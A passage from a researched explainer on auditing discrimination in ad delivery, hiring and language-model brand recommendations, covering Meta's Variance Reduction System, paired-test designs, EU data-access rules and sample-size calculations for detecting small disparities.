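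Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%. A higher threshold reduces mistakes but leaves more people unclassified. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of the reviewer's reports, tested the threshold on invented users and ads. Raising it from 50% to 60% increased the average variance from 5.0% to 9.3% and cut the share of ads within the 10% limit from 96.0% to 59.5%. The effect on real ads may differ, but coverage depends partly on how Meta classifies people. Guidehouse accepted 50% because it is common practice.

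Meta also adds random noise to the counts of impressions in each group, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. This technique is called differential privacy. With the version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. Meta hasn't published its values. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and $\delta$ were 1 in 100,000, $\sigma$ would be about 10 impressions. Meta adds fresh noise to each batch of impressions, so after 25 batches the total noise would typically be about 48.

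Noise tends to increase measured variance, because a random error in either direction makes a balanced ad look skewed. In Guidehouse's test, noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. Noise therefore probably made Meta's coverage look worse on average. The 2024 report gives two exceptions: data with many ads just above a threshold, and data with many ads that have few impressions.

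### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented. For every housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received the eligible and actual impressions in each group and Meta's variance figure. It recalculated variance and coverage and got exactly the same coverage as Meta.

This agreement confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts it used. Guidehouse had no user-level data from real ads, so it tested Meta's race estimates and calculations on invented data. It also ran no test ads and, according to Imana and colleagues, received no information about costs. The settlement let the reviewer request anything necessary to verify the targets and take disputes to court, but the reviewer's job did not include checking whether more people were seeing housing ads.

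Imana and colleagues also write that Meta didn't tell the reviewer how strong the privacy noise was. But Guidehouse's 2024 report says that the parties' compliance agreement defines the noise settings, and Guidehouse cites that agreement throughout. The reviewer therefore probably knew the settings, although the public doesn't.

Sampling is another source of error. Meta estimates the eligible ratio from a sample of about 6,000 users, which gives a margin of error of at least 1.3 percentage points. Some samples had 385 users or fewer, where the margin is 5 points, as large as the stricter of the two variance thresholds. Guidehouse examined the effect of these small samples and found that Meta had beaten its targets by more than the sampling error could explain.

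### The same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of VRS on real ads. They ran each ad twice, once with VRS on and once with it off, whereas earlier outside audits had compared different ads to isolate the platform's part in a skew. Advertisers turn VRS on by declaring that an ad is for housing. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would break Meta's rules, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and two universities, and declared one copy of each as housing.

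Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender made 36 pairs.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 ads, so there was less to correct.

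The researchers didn't know Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratios of the ads with VRS, which were 42% Black and 58% white. This choice partly guarantees the result, since ads with similar ratios will be close to their average even if Meta's real target is different. But Meta had matched more of the white voters to accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black, so the estimate is probably close.

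On average, ads with VRS also reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. The two copies in each pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, which means they may have faced different competition. The ads were small, and none was actually for housing, so the effect of VRS on reach and price could be quite different for a large landlord.

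VRS reduced skew much less in the ad categories that Meta had added voluntarily. Black users received 43% to 44% of the hair-product ad's impressions when the researchers declared it as housing, 55% to 60% when they declared it as employment or credit, and 60% to 65% without VRS. The test used only one ad on three audiences, but all the ads declared as employment or credit had a variance above 10%. Meta has no public targets for employment or credit ads.

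### Ways to meet the targets without helping

Imana and colleagues criticize the settlement itself on three grounds. The first is that it counts impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance.

The settlement also counts every ad equally, no matter how many impressions it gets. Meta can leave 19% of ads above the 10% limit for race, and those can be the largest ads. The researchers estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political ads with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. The researchers have no evidence that Meta favoured small ads in this way, but they recommend separate targets for large and small advertisers to rule this out.

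Finally, the settlement permits levelling down, which means closing a gap by giving the better-off group less without giving the worse-off group more. Suppose an ad would get 600 impressions from women and 400 from men, with equal eligible ratios. Cutting the women's impressions to 400 would reduce the variance from 10% to zero without showing the ad to any more men. Similarly, in four of the hair-product ad's six pairs, VRS reduced the number of people the ad reached in both groups. The researchers suggest requiring that total impressions don't fall.

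*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Upturn, turns these criticisms into minimum standards for any such system. It relies on the same experiments, so it isn't independent evidence that VRS falls short. It adds that the target shouldn't depend on past ad delivery, as the eligible ratio does, and that VRS doesn't address disability, national origin or combinations of race and sex. For example, an eligible audience might be equally divided among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, its variance is zero for both race and sex, although no Black woman or white man has seen it.

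### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested a much simpler alternative. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Small campaigns, at least, can therefore achieve balanced delivery without the higher cost of VRS.

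Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Housing advertisers also couldn't split their budgets this way themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options that describe race or sex. The researchers propose that Meta split the budgets for them, using the estimates it already makes for VRS. Meta would then be openly assigning money by race, which might be harder to defend in court than using a controller that never receives a user's race.

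### A thousand ads that all pass

Meta could comply perfectly with the settlement and still cause a large, diffuse harm. Suppose 1,000 housing ads get 10,000 impressions each, and women's eligible ratio is 50% for all of them. If every ad delivers 46% of its impressions to women, each has a variance of 4% and passes both thresholds, so coverage is 100%. But 400 impressions per ad, or 400,000 in total, have gone to men instead of women.

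If 500 of the ads favoured men by four points and the other 500 favoured women, coverage would be the same and the net loss would be zero. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because it drops the plus or minus sign for each ad before anyone adds up the results. A better total for group $g$ keeps the sign and gives larger ads more weight. With $I_a$ as the number of impressions of ad $a$,

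$$T_g = \sum_a I_a\,(D_{g,a} - E_{g,a}).$$

For women, this gives −400,000 in the first case and zero in the second. Guidehouse already received the counts needed to calculate it. Privacy noise would be a minor problem. Noise of 48 impressions per ad would typically add up to about 1,500 over the 1,000 ads, because independent errors mostly cancel. Mistakes in estimating race wouldn't cancel like this, since BISG makes the same mistakes on every ad.

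### After June 2026

The agreement was due to end on June 27, 2026. There appears to be no public report that the court extended it or ended it early, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have announced whether VRS is still running. The latest reviewer's report on the department's case page is the fifth, which Guidehouse updated in December 2024, but the department has not updated the page since January 2025. Austin's post was last updated in December 2023.

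If the agreement ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to run VRS, meet the targets or report its results, and the court can no longer enforce the agreement. The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations would also have ended, but the government permanently gave up its claims from before the settlement. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads. But a new federal case over unequal delivery looks unlikely while the government is retreating from disparate-impact enforcement, and a private plaintiff would have to prove the skew without the data that Meta gave Guidehouse.

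## Audit designs that isolate a shift

An outsider who can't see a platform's records can still run an experiment on it. The auditor sends two requests that differ in one feature, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the results. If everything else is the same, the average difference over many pairs is the probability shift that the feature causes. In this design, called a paired test, the request without the feature serves as the baseline. Auditors who can't run a paired test have to compare real users' results and work out what else differed between those users.

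| Design | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | The applicant's name or another personal detail | The job and, at least on average, the qualifications |
| Paired ads | The ad, or one setting of it | Audience, budget and time |
| Automated accounts | One trait or habit of the simulated user | Everything else the account does |
| Donated data | Whatever differs between the volunteers | Nothing, except through later matching |
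| Repeated queries to a language model | One part of the prompt | The rest of the prompt, the model and its settings |
| Platform logs | Whatever differed in real use | Nothing, unless the platform randomized something |

### Paired applications

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. At each firm, they applied for up to 125 jobs, all in different counties. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which analyses the same experiment, reports that they worked in five waves and tried to send each job four pairs of applications. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

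The researchers also randomly varied details such as sex and age between the two applications in a pair. These details were therefore about equally common among Black and white names and couldn't explain a difference in the averages.

Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, a difference no single applicant could have noticed. The contact rates were therefore about 23% for applicants with Black names and 25% for the others. That is an impact ratio of 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

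Finding out which firms were responsible was harder. The average firm received fewer than 800 applications, so luck alone could easily move its measured gap by 2 or 3 points, as much as the average gap itself. A list of the firms with the largest measured gaps would include some that were merely unlucky. Kline and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the spread between firms was real:

$$\text{variance of measured gaps} = \text{variance of true gaps} + \text{variance from luck}.$$

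After they removed the part due to luck, the true gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so firms differed a great deal.

They then used a refinement of the false discovery rate that estimates how many firms are fair. If $F$ firms are fair and $k$ firms have a p-value below a threshold $t$, the expected share of false alarms among those $k$ firms is roughly

$$\frac{F \times t}{k}.$$

Suppose 40 of 100 firms are fair and 24 firms have a p-value below 0.03. About 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 of the 24 are false alarms, or 5%. If 90 firms were fair, at most about 13 would fall below the same threshold, and a fifth of them would be false alarms. The same p-value is stronger evidence against a firm when discrimination is common.

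The experiment flagged 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with false alarms held to 5% of the firms flagged. About one of the 23 may therefore be on the list by mistake, and the data don't show which. The 23 firms accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost in the experiment.

In the results for sex, opposite shifts cancelled out. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The true gap between men and women varied across firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, larger than for race. Yet only one firm, a clothing retailer that favoured women, met the 5% standard, partly because the method estimated that fewer firms discriminate by sex than by race.

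An experiment like this can show that names changed employers' responses, but not whether a recruiter or software caused the change, or who would eventually have been hired. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside companies that run firms' hiring websites, so they doubt that screening software explains the differences between firms. Software could still add a similar penalty at every firm.

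### The same test on ranking software

An auditor with direct access to a ranking program can test it without waiting for employers to reply. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested the kind of program that matches candidates to jobs. They used language models to write résumés without personal details for 100 candidates in each of five jobs, then to produce nine variants of each résumé that signalled traits such as sex, age, disability or North African origin. The program scored every version by how closely the résumé's embedding matched the job's.

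Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four were labelled "investigate", a category between pass and fail, and none failed. The variant for an older woman with a disability raised the average score by 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That shift was statistically significant but passed because it was within the paper's tolerance of 0.02.

These passes are weak evidence of fairness. Every variant changes at least two traits, so a penalty for one could cancel a bonus for another. The test also ranks each candidate only against others with the same variant. If the program took 0.05 off the score of everyone with a disability, their order among themselves would stay the same. Every check based on ranks would pass, and only the check on scores would catch the penalty. On a real shortlist, these candidates would compete with people whose scores had not been lowered. A better test would alter one résumé at a time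 and leave the rest of the pool unchanged.

The candidates were also synthetic, and the program was not a deployed product. The paper presents the results as a worked example of the method.

### Paired ads

An advertiser can't choose which individuals see an ad, so an ad audit compares the audiences that two ads reach. The paired campaigns that tested Meta's Variance Reduction System used two copies of the same ad. US law lets employers prefer qualified people, so a platform could argue that a job ad reaches mostly men because more of the qualified users are men. To rule out this defence, an earlier audit, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021), used ads for different employers.

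The researchers ran pairs of ads for jobs that need similar qualifications at companies with very different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. A second pair advertised for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and a third for sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller. Both ads in a pair ran at the same time, with the same target audience and $50 budget.

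Let $w$ be the share of women among the qualified users who were online during the run. If delivery depended only on qualifications and chance, the share of women in each ad's audience would be close to $w$. An outsider can't observe $w$, but it is the same for both ads, so it drops out when their audiences are compared. A difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the platform's choices.

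On Facebook, all nine runs (three pairs of ads, each with three audiences) showed a statistically significant gender difference. The Instacart ad reached a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, and the Netflix ad a larger share than the Nvidia ad, in line with the companies' workforces. In these runs, the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to respond. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three runs for every pair. The advertiser's chosen goal therefore can't fully explain the gaps.

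On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs showed a statistically significant skew, and barely. One such result in nine tests is weak evidence, but the runs were too small to rule out a modest skew. In one run with about 900 impressions in total, women received 49% of the Domino's impressions and 54% of the Instacart impressions, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

LinkedIn also doesn't tell advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers inferred it from the location of each impression. Using North Carolina voter records, they targeted only men in half of the state's counties and only women in the other half. In some runs they swapped the two halves. LinkedIn hides the location when very few people in a county see an ad, so they lost between 31% and 44% of the impressions in the runs for which they give figures.

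Such a comparison can't measure how far either ad is from neutral. If Facebook kept both driver ads from the same share of women, the two audiences would match and the audit would find nothing. The argument also depends on the jobs needing the same qualifications. The experiments cost nearly $5,000 in advertising and took several months to prepare.

### Automated accounts and donated data

An auditor can test what users see by writing software that opens accounts, gives them chosen traits or habits and records the results. Imana and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment of this kind by Datta, Tschantz and Datta, in which Google accounts set to female got fewer ads for high-paying jobs. The experiment could show that the setting made a difference, but not whether the cause was Google's algorithm or competition between advertisers. Most platforms ban such accounts, and creating them takes a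 lot of work. New accounts also lack the years of history that shape a real person's results.

Donated data solve the problem of realism because they come from real users. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see, or they download their history from a platform and share it. But the auditor doesn't control the conditions, so if women among the volunteers see fewer ads for well-paid jobs, the reason could be their sex, their earlier clicks or an advertiser's targeting. The auditor can compare women and men with similar histories, but this accounts only for differences recorded in the data. People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

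A donated feed contains the posts that the platform displayed, but not the ones it considered and left out. This more basic gap matters for providers because the auditor can't calculate what chance an omitted post had of being shown.

An auditor can combine the two methods by having pairs of automated accounts that differ in one trait replay a volunteer's real history. Using real histories makes the test more realistic while keeping the comparison controlled.

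### Repeated queries to a language model

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) estimated brands' output probabilities in *The Popular Get More Popular* by asking models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity 80 shopping questions in Italian. They based the questions on real searches about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, and none named a brand. They asked each question alone and after each of three short descriptions of the buyer, with web search on and off, ten times in every condition, which gave 80 × 4 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 19,200 answers.

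The researchers measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for its name on Google. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the model, and those in the least popular fifth appeared in less than 1%. With web search on, the models named brands in the most popular fifth, and cited their websites, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Popular brands had about the same advantage in the text of the answers with web search off.

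These figures measure a pattern but can't show that it is unfair, because popular brands may be better or easier to buy. They also leave out brands that no model named at least five times in a sector, so the true advantage of popularity is probably larger.

Monaco and colleagues ran a second experiment with web search off to hold the product fixed. They gave four models a question and the text of five product pages and asked for a ranking. They changed only one page, which usually ranked near the middle and so could move up or down. They replaced every name on that page with a placeholder, then filled the placeholders with either real or invented names, leaving every other word the same.

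| Change to the page | Places gained, out of five |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product names instead of invented ones | 0.44 |
| Real brand name instead of an invented one, same invented product name | 0.30 |
| More popular real brand instead of a less popular one, same invented product name | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Text rewritten to appeal to AI systems, same facts | 0.02 (not significant) |

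The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the brand name alone runs from 0.13 to 0.51 places. A familiar name therefore helps a page even when the product is identical, but a more famous name doesn't detectably help more than a less famous one. The ratios of 1.4 to 2.8 in the first study can't be read as the effect of fame on equal products. They may arise earlier, when a model recalls or searches for brands to consider.

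An average gain of 0.30 places also doesn't determine how much more exposure the page gets. If shoppers look only at the first recommendation, exposure depends on how often the new name moves the page into first place.

### Changing the shopper

In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) held the question fixed and changed a sentence describing the user, for example as the founder of a one-person company or a British shopper looking for value. They tested ten such personas on two models, one of them at two settings, for a total of 2,000 runs. They work for a company called Unusual, and the paper includes marketing advice.

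The overlap between two sets of recommended brands is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either. If one set has brands A, B and C and the other has B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Two batches of answers to the same persona had an average overlap of 0.42 to 0.51. For different personas, the overlap was 0.22 to 0.35, lower by 0.12 to 0.20.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because each same-persona batch combined five runs and each batch in the other comparison combined ten. Same-persona batches of ten would probably overlap more, so the persona's true effect may be larger than the paper's estimate.

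Jack and colleagues also report that changing the persona replaced only 20% to 29% of category leaders but up to 75% of mid-sized brands. These figures include the turnover that occurs when the same persona asks again. That turnover is probably greater for brands that come up less often, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

A change of brands isn't in itself a harm, since a small British firm and a large American one may need different software. But a brand's chance of appearing in an answer depends on who asks, so an audit that uses only questions with no description of the buyer can misjudge how often the brand appears in real use. In the Italian audit, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred when the question came alone, and in 0.80 to 0.89 more when a description of the buyer came first. Using only questions without descriptions would therefore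 slightly exaggerate the advantage of popular brands.

### Controls for tiny shifts

Ordinary noise can easily be larger than a small shift. An auditor can measure this noise by sending pairs of identical requests. Even these can produce different results, since two sets of chatbot recommendations rarely overlap completely, and any random change in a ranking adds to the average number of places that candidates move. The auditor should therefore compare the difference in results between altered requests with the difference between identical ones.

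The résumé test lacks a control for rewording. With the variants, 84% to 92% of the original top ten candidates stayed in the top ten. The paper compares this with a baseline of 100%, which comes from matching the neutral résumés against themselves. But a language model rewrote every variant, and rewording alone can change a score. A second neutral rewrite of each résumé would show how much of the turnover was unrelated to sex, age or disability.

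Running both halves of a pair at the same time keeps outside conditions equal. Suppose women make up 50% of a site's users in the morning and 45% in the evening. If one ad ran in the morning and its twin ran in the evening, the share of women in their audiences would differ by five percentage points, even if the platform treated the ads identically.

Auditors also need to control the order of items in a prompt. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had language models rank skincare products and varied the products' quality, list position and brand. Position explained 6.5% of the variation in the rankings, while brand explained only 1.2%. An auditor who always listed the famous brand first could mistake an effect of position for a preference for the brand. Monaco and colleagues avoided this by using ten orders in which each page took each position equally often. Random shuffling achieves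 the same balance on average.

Personalization can carry over from one test to the next. If the first ad in a series attracts mostly men, the platform may learn to show the next one to men as well. To avoid this, Imana and colleagues generally used new but equivalent audiences for later runs. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, no two job applicants to the same firm shared an email address or phone number. With a chatbot, the auditor should start a new conversation for each test and turn off any memory of earlier ones.

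Companies can also update a model without announcing it. If an auditor tests one version of a prompt in the first week and the other in the second, an update in between could be mistaken for a shift. Alternating the two versions exposes both to the same changes, and repeating a fixed set of questions throughout the audit can reveal when the model's behaviour changed. Jack and colleagues ran everything on a single day, which limits the problem but can't show whether the effect lasts. This matters because a tilt has to keep its direction to add up to a diffuse harm. The racial gaps that Kline and colleagues measured did persist.

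### Whether artificial tests represent real use

A platform can object to any of these experiments by saying that real people don't behave like the fictitious people an auditor creates. The objection is weakest against the job applications, which employers evidently found believable, since they contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants as in a well-known earlier experiment. But many Black applicants have names that don't signal their race, so the 2.1-point gap measures the effect of a distinctive name rather than the average disadvantage of all Black applicants.

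Results from artificial product comparisons are harder to apply to real shopping. In another of their experiments, Chu and Hou gave models ten skincare products that were identical except for the brand, one real and nine invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 67 if they had chosen evenly. In separate head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand won half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Shoppers rarely face ten identical products, so the result of the ten-product test is weak evidence of how many sales a new brand would lose.

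The tests establish that a shift exists under certain conditions, but its overall size depends on how common those conditions are. If $f_c$ is the share of real requests made under condition $c$, and $d_c$ is the shift under that condition, then

$$\text{overall shift} = \sum_c f_c\,d_c.$$

If a brand loses 10 percentage points only when products are nearly tied, its overall shift is 1 point when near-ties make up 10% of requests and 0.1 points when they make up 1%. An experiment can estimate the shift in each context, $d_c$, but the share of requests from each context, $f_c$, has to come from records of real use.

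Questions based on real searches, as in the Italian audit, are a step in that direction. But that audit sent them through companies' developer interfaces, where hidden instructions and other settings can differ from those in the consumer apps.

### Platform logs and access under EU law

Logs record what real users asked for and what the system gave them. If they also include the items that the system considered and rejected, an auditor can calculate how many chances each provider had to be chosen. The pymetrics records showed how much such data can reveal about outcomes in real use, but also that logs alone can't separate the effect of group membership from the effects of other differences between applicants. Causal evidence requires the platform to have randomized something, as Thumbtack did when it swapped neighbouring search results, or to rerun old requests with one feature changed.

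Outsiders have lost much of their access to platform data. X ended free research access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these include services from Meta, Google, X and LinkedIn, and in August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. Hiring vendors with fewer users fall outside these rules.

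Article 40 offers two kinds of access, which the Romanian regulator ANCOM describes in *Researchers' access to data*. Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at non-profit organizations, request data that are already public, and Article 40(4) lets officially vetted researchers request internal data. The European Commission published the detailed rules for internal data in July 2025.

Vetted researchers may study only "systemic risks" to the EU, but these include discrimination and other effects on fundamental rights, so an audit of diffuse harm could qualify. Bruns (2026) summarizes the other conditions in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, drawing on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work, meet strict data-security standards and show that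 they can't get the data elsewhere. They can be based outside the EU, and they must apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, makes the final decision.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Bruns reports that regulators had approved none as of 16 September. The route to internal data had therefore produced no audit results by then. To help later applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their own rejected application in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

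Access to public data has progressed further, though platforms disagree about what counts as public and handle requests very differently. The Commission has fined X and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress in cases over the obligation to provide this access. But public posts and view counts usually don't show which other items were candidates for the same slot.

The internal data could fill that gap if researchers knew what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes the catalogues so far as superficial. Researchers have also asked for the records of platforms' own A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a different version of a feature. These records could be especially valuable for studying small shifts, because the platform has already randomized real users on a scale that no outside auditor could afford.

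## How small a shift an audit can detect

An audit needs hundreds of thousands of results per group to distinguish a shift of a tenth of a percentage point from chance. A large platform logs that many in days, but few outside auditors collect so many.

### The sample for a single comparison

Suppose an auditor of the imaginary job site records $n$ chances for each group and counts how often a listing reached a top slot. Group A's true rate is $p_A = 0.050$ and group B's is $p_B = 0.049$. The measured gap varies by chance from one sample to the next, with a standard error of

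$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of samples, the measured gap falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true shift. The test therefore has 80% power when the true shift equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}.$$

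For the job site, that is 7.84 × 0.0941 / 0.001², or about 740,000 chances per group. As before, halving the tilt quadruples the number, to about 3 million.

The smallest detectable shift is the smallest one that an audit of a given size would detect with a stated power, here 80%.

| Chances per group | Smallest detectable shift from 5% | Power to detect a shift of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.8 points | 5% |
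| 10,000 | 0.83 points | 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.27 points | 18% |
| 740,000 | 0.10 points | 80% |
| 3 million | 0.05 points | over 99% |

With 2,000 chances per group, the audit would find a significant gap 5.2% of the time on the tilted site and 5.0% of the time on a perfectly fair one, so it is useless for telling them apart. The experiment with 83,000 fictitious job applications could reliably detect an average gap in contact rates of about 0.8 percentage points. That was enough to detect the 2.1-point gap it found, but not a tilt like the job site's. The job site itself logs 740,000 chances per group in under three days.

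Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a more general formula. If $N$ is the total sample, $w$ is group A's share of it, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a single observation in each group, $d$ is the shift to detect and $d_0$ is a gap that the auditor will tolerate, then

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{w} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{1-w}\right)}{(d - d_0)^2}.$$

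An audit needs more data if the regulator tolerates a small gap. If the regulator would accept a gap of 0.05 points, for example, the auditor has to distinguish a gap of 0.1 points from 0.05 instead of from zero, which again takes 3 million chances per group.

The number of samples an audit needs also depends on what it measures. In the tutorial's example of a model that predicts income, comparing how often the model correctly identifies positive cases in each group takes about 1.6 times as many samples as comparing how often it predicts a positive. An auditor who compares only equally relevant listings faces a similar increase, because the other listings no longer count. The formula also requires the variances in advance, and Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from earlier audits or a small pilot.

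### Results that rise and fall together

The figure of 740,000 assumes that every chance is independent of the others. But if a recruiter's search happens to suit one of group B's listings, it may well suit the rest. When each search contributes $m$ listings from the same group, and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the required sample grows by the design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

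With 20 listings per search and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The auditor then needs about 1.4 million chances per group.

Even a very small correlation matters when the clusters are large. If workers' own chances typically differ from their group's average by two percentage points, the correlation between two results for the same worker is less than 0.01. With 2,000 chances per worker, the design effect is still about 18, and the audit needs about 13 million chances per group, from about 6,600 workers. Collecting more chances from the same workers hardly helps, and no amount of data on fewer than about 6,300 workers per group would give 80% power. If the auditor instead took 17 chances from each of a group's 50,000 workers, about 840,000 chances per group would be enough.

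Chatbot audits have the same problem when they repeat a few questions many times. In one dataset that Żatuchin analysed, three models each answered 250 questions five times. About 84% of the variation in the number of brands named, on a log scale, was between combinations of model and question, and the rest was between repeated answers. The design effect for five repetitions is then 1 + 4 × 0.84, or about 4.4. An auditor estimating an average across questions therefore learns little more from five answers to the same question than from one, and would do better to ask new questions.

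Repetition does help an auditor compare two versions of a single prompt. In Żatuchin's simulations, reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 repetitions of each version for a large difference in the number of brands named, at least 30 for a medium one and more than 40 for a small one. An auditor who tracks a single brand needs many more repetitions. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the probability that an answer names the brand takes about 385 answers to each version.

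Żatuchin had to withdraw the study's first recommendations, which set fixed numbers of repetitions, such as 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The analysis code had replaced the study data with synthetic data, and one test had counted the word "Research" instead of brands. The corrected version advises a pilot of about ten repetitions. The number needed to tell prompts apart reliably is then four times the variance between repeated answers, divided by the variance between prompts. This formula gives one repetition for the 250 questions, but no usable number for five versions of one gift question, because the variance between those versions was too uncertain.

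Caution is also warranted because Żatuchin runs the company that sells the procedure, and all the brand data came from the same research group. The power figures don't depend on the withdrawn results, but they may be somewhat pessimistic. In an outside dataset in which ChatGPT answered political questions 100 times, typical power for large differences was 43% with five repetitions and 80% with ten.

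### Small groups and guessed labels

An audit also needs a larger sample when the groups are unequal in size. If group B accounts for 10% of the chances instead of half, the total sample rises from about 1.5 million to 4.1 million. Extra data on group A can't fully make up for a shortage in group B. Even if the auditor knew group A's rate exactly, detecting the tilt would take about 370,000 chances from group B.

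Often the auditor also has to guess who belongs to which group. Suppose a share $e_A$ of the people labelled A really belong to B, and a share $e_B$ of those labelled B really belong to A. If the mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the results, then

$$\text{visible shift} = (1 - e_A - e_B) \times \text{true shift}.$$

If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the measured shift is 70% of the true one. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1/0.7², roughly doubling to 1.5 million per group.

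Real labels can be much less accurate. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested BISG, the surname-and-ZIP-code method that Meta uses, on 100,000 North Carolina voters. At Meta's threshold of 50%, 47% of the people it labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. With these errors, an audit would measure only about 38% of the true gap, so it would need roughly seven times the sample that accurate labels would require. Raising the threshold to 70% lowered the share of white people among those labelled Black to 38%.

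Imana and colleagues simulated ad audits in which about 650 people saw each ad. When Black users' chance of seeing the ad was between about 74% and 92% of the neutral rate, and white users' chance was higher than that rate by the same amount, audits using true race labels would have detected the skew, but audits using guessed labels missed it. They propose a correction that uses the known error rates of the guesses to estimate how many people of each race saw the ad. It recovers the size of the skew on average, but it also magnifies sampling error. Their significance test treats the corrected counts as observed counts, which would produce too many false alarms. They acknowledge that their method leaves out this uncertainty.

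The paper's proof that guessing people's race always shrinks the measured gap assumes that the ad system responds to their true race. If it responds directly to surnames or neighbourhoods, mistakes in the guesses are related to the results. The paper cites research on Uber users in which guessed race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities, though it could still help identify their direction.

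Each of these problems multiplies the sample an audit needs. If each search returns 20 listings, only 70% of the shift is visible and the group makes up a tenth of the data, the total sample needed for the job site rises from 1.5 million to about 16 million.

### Searching many subgroups

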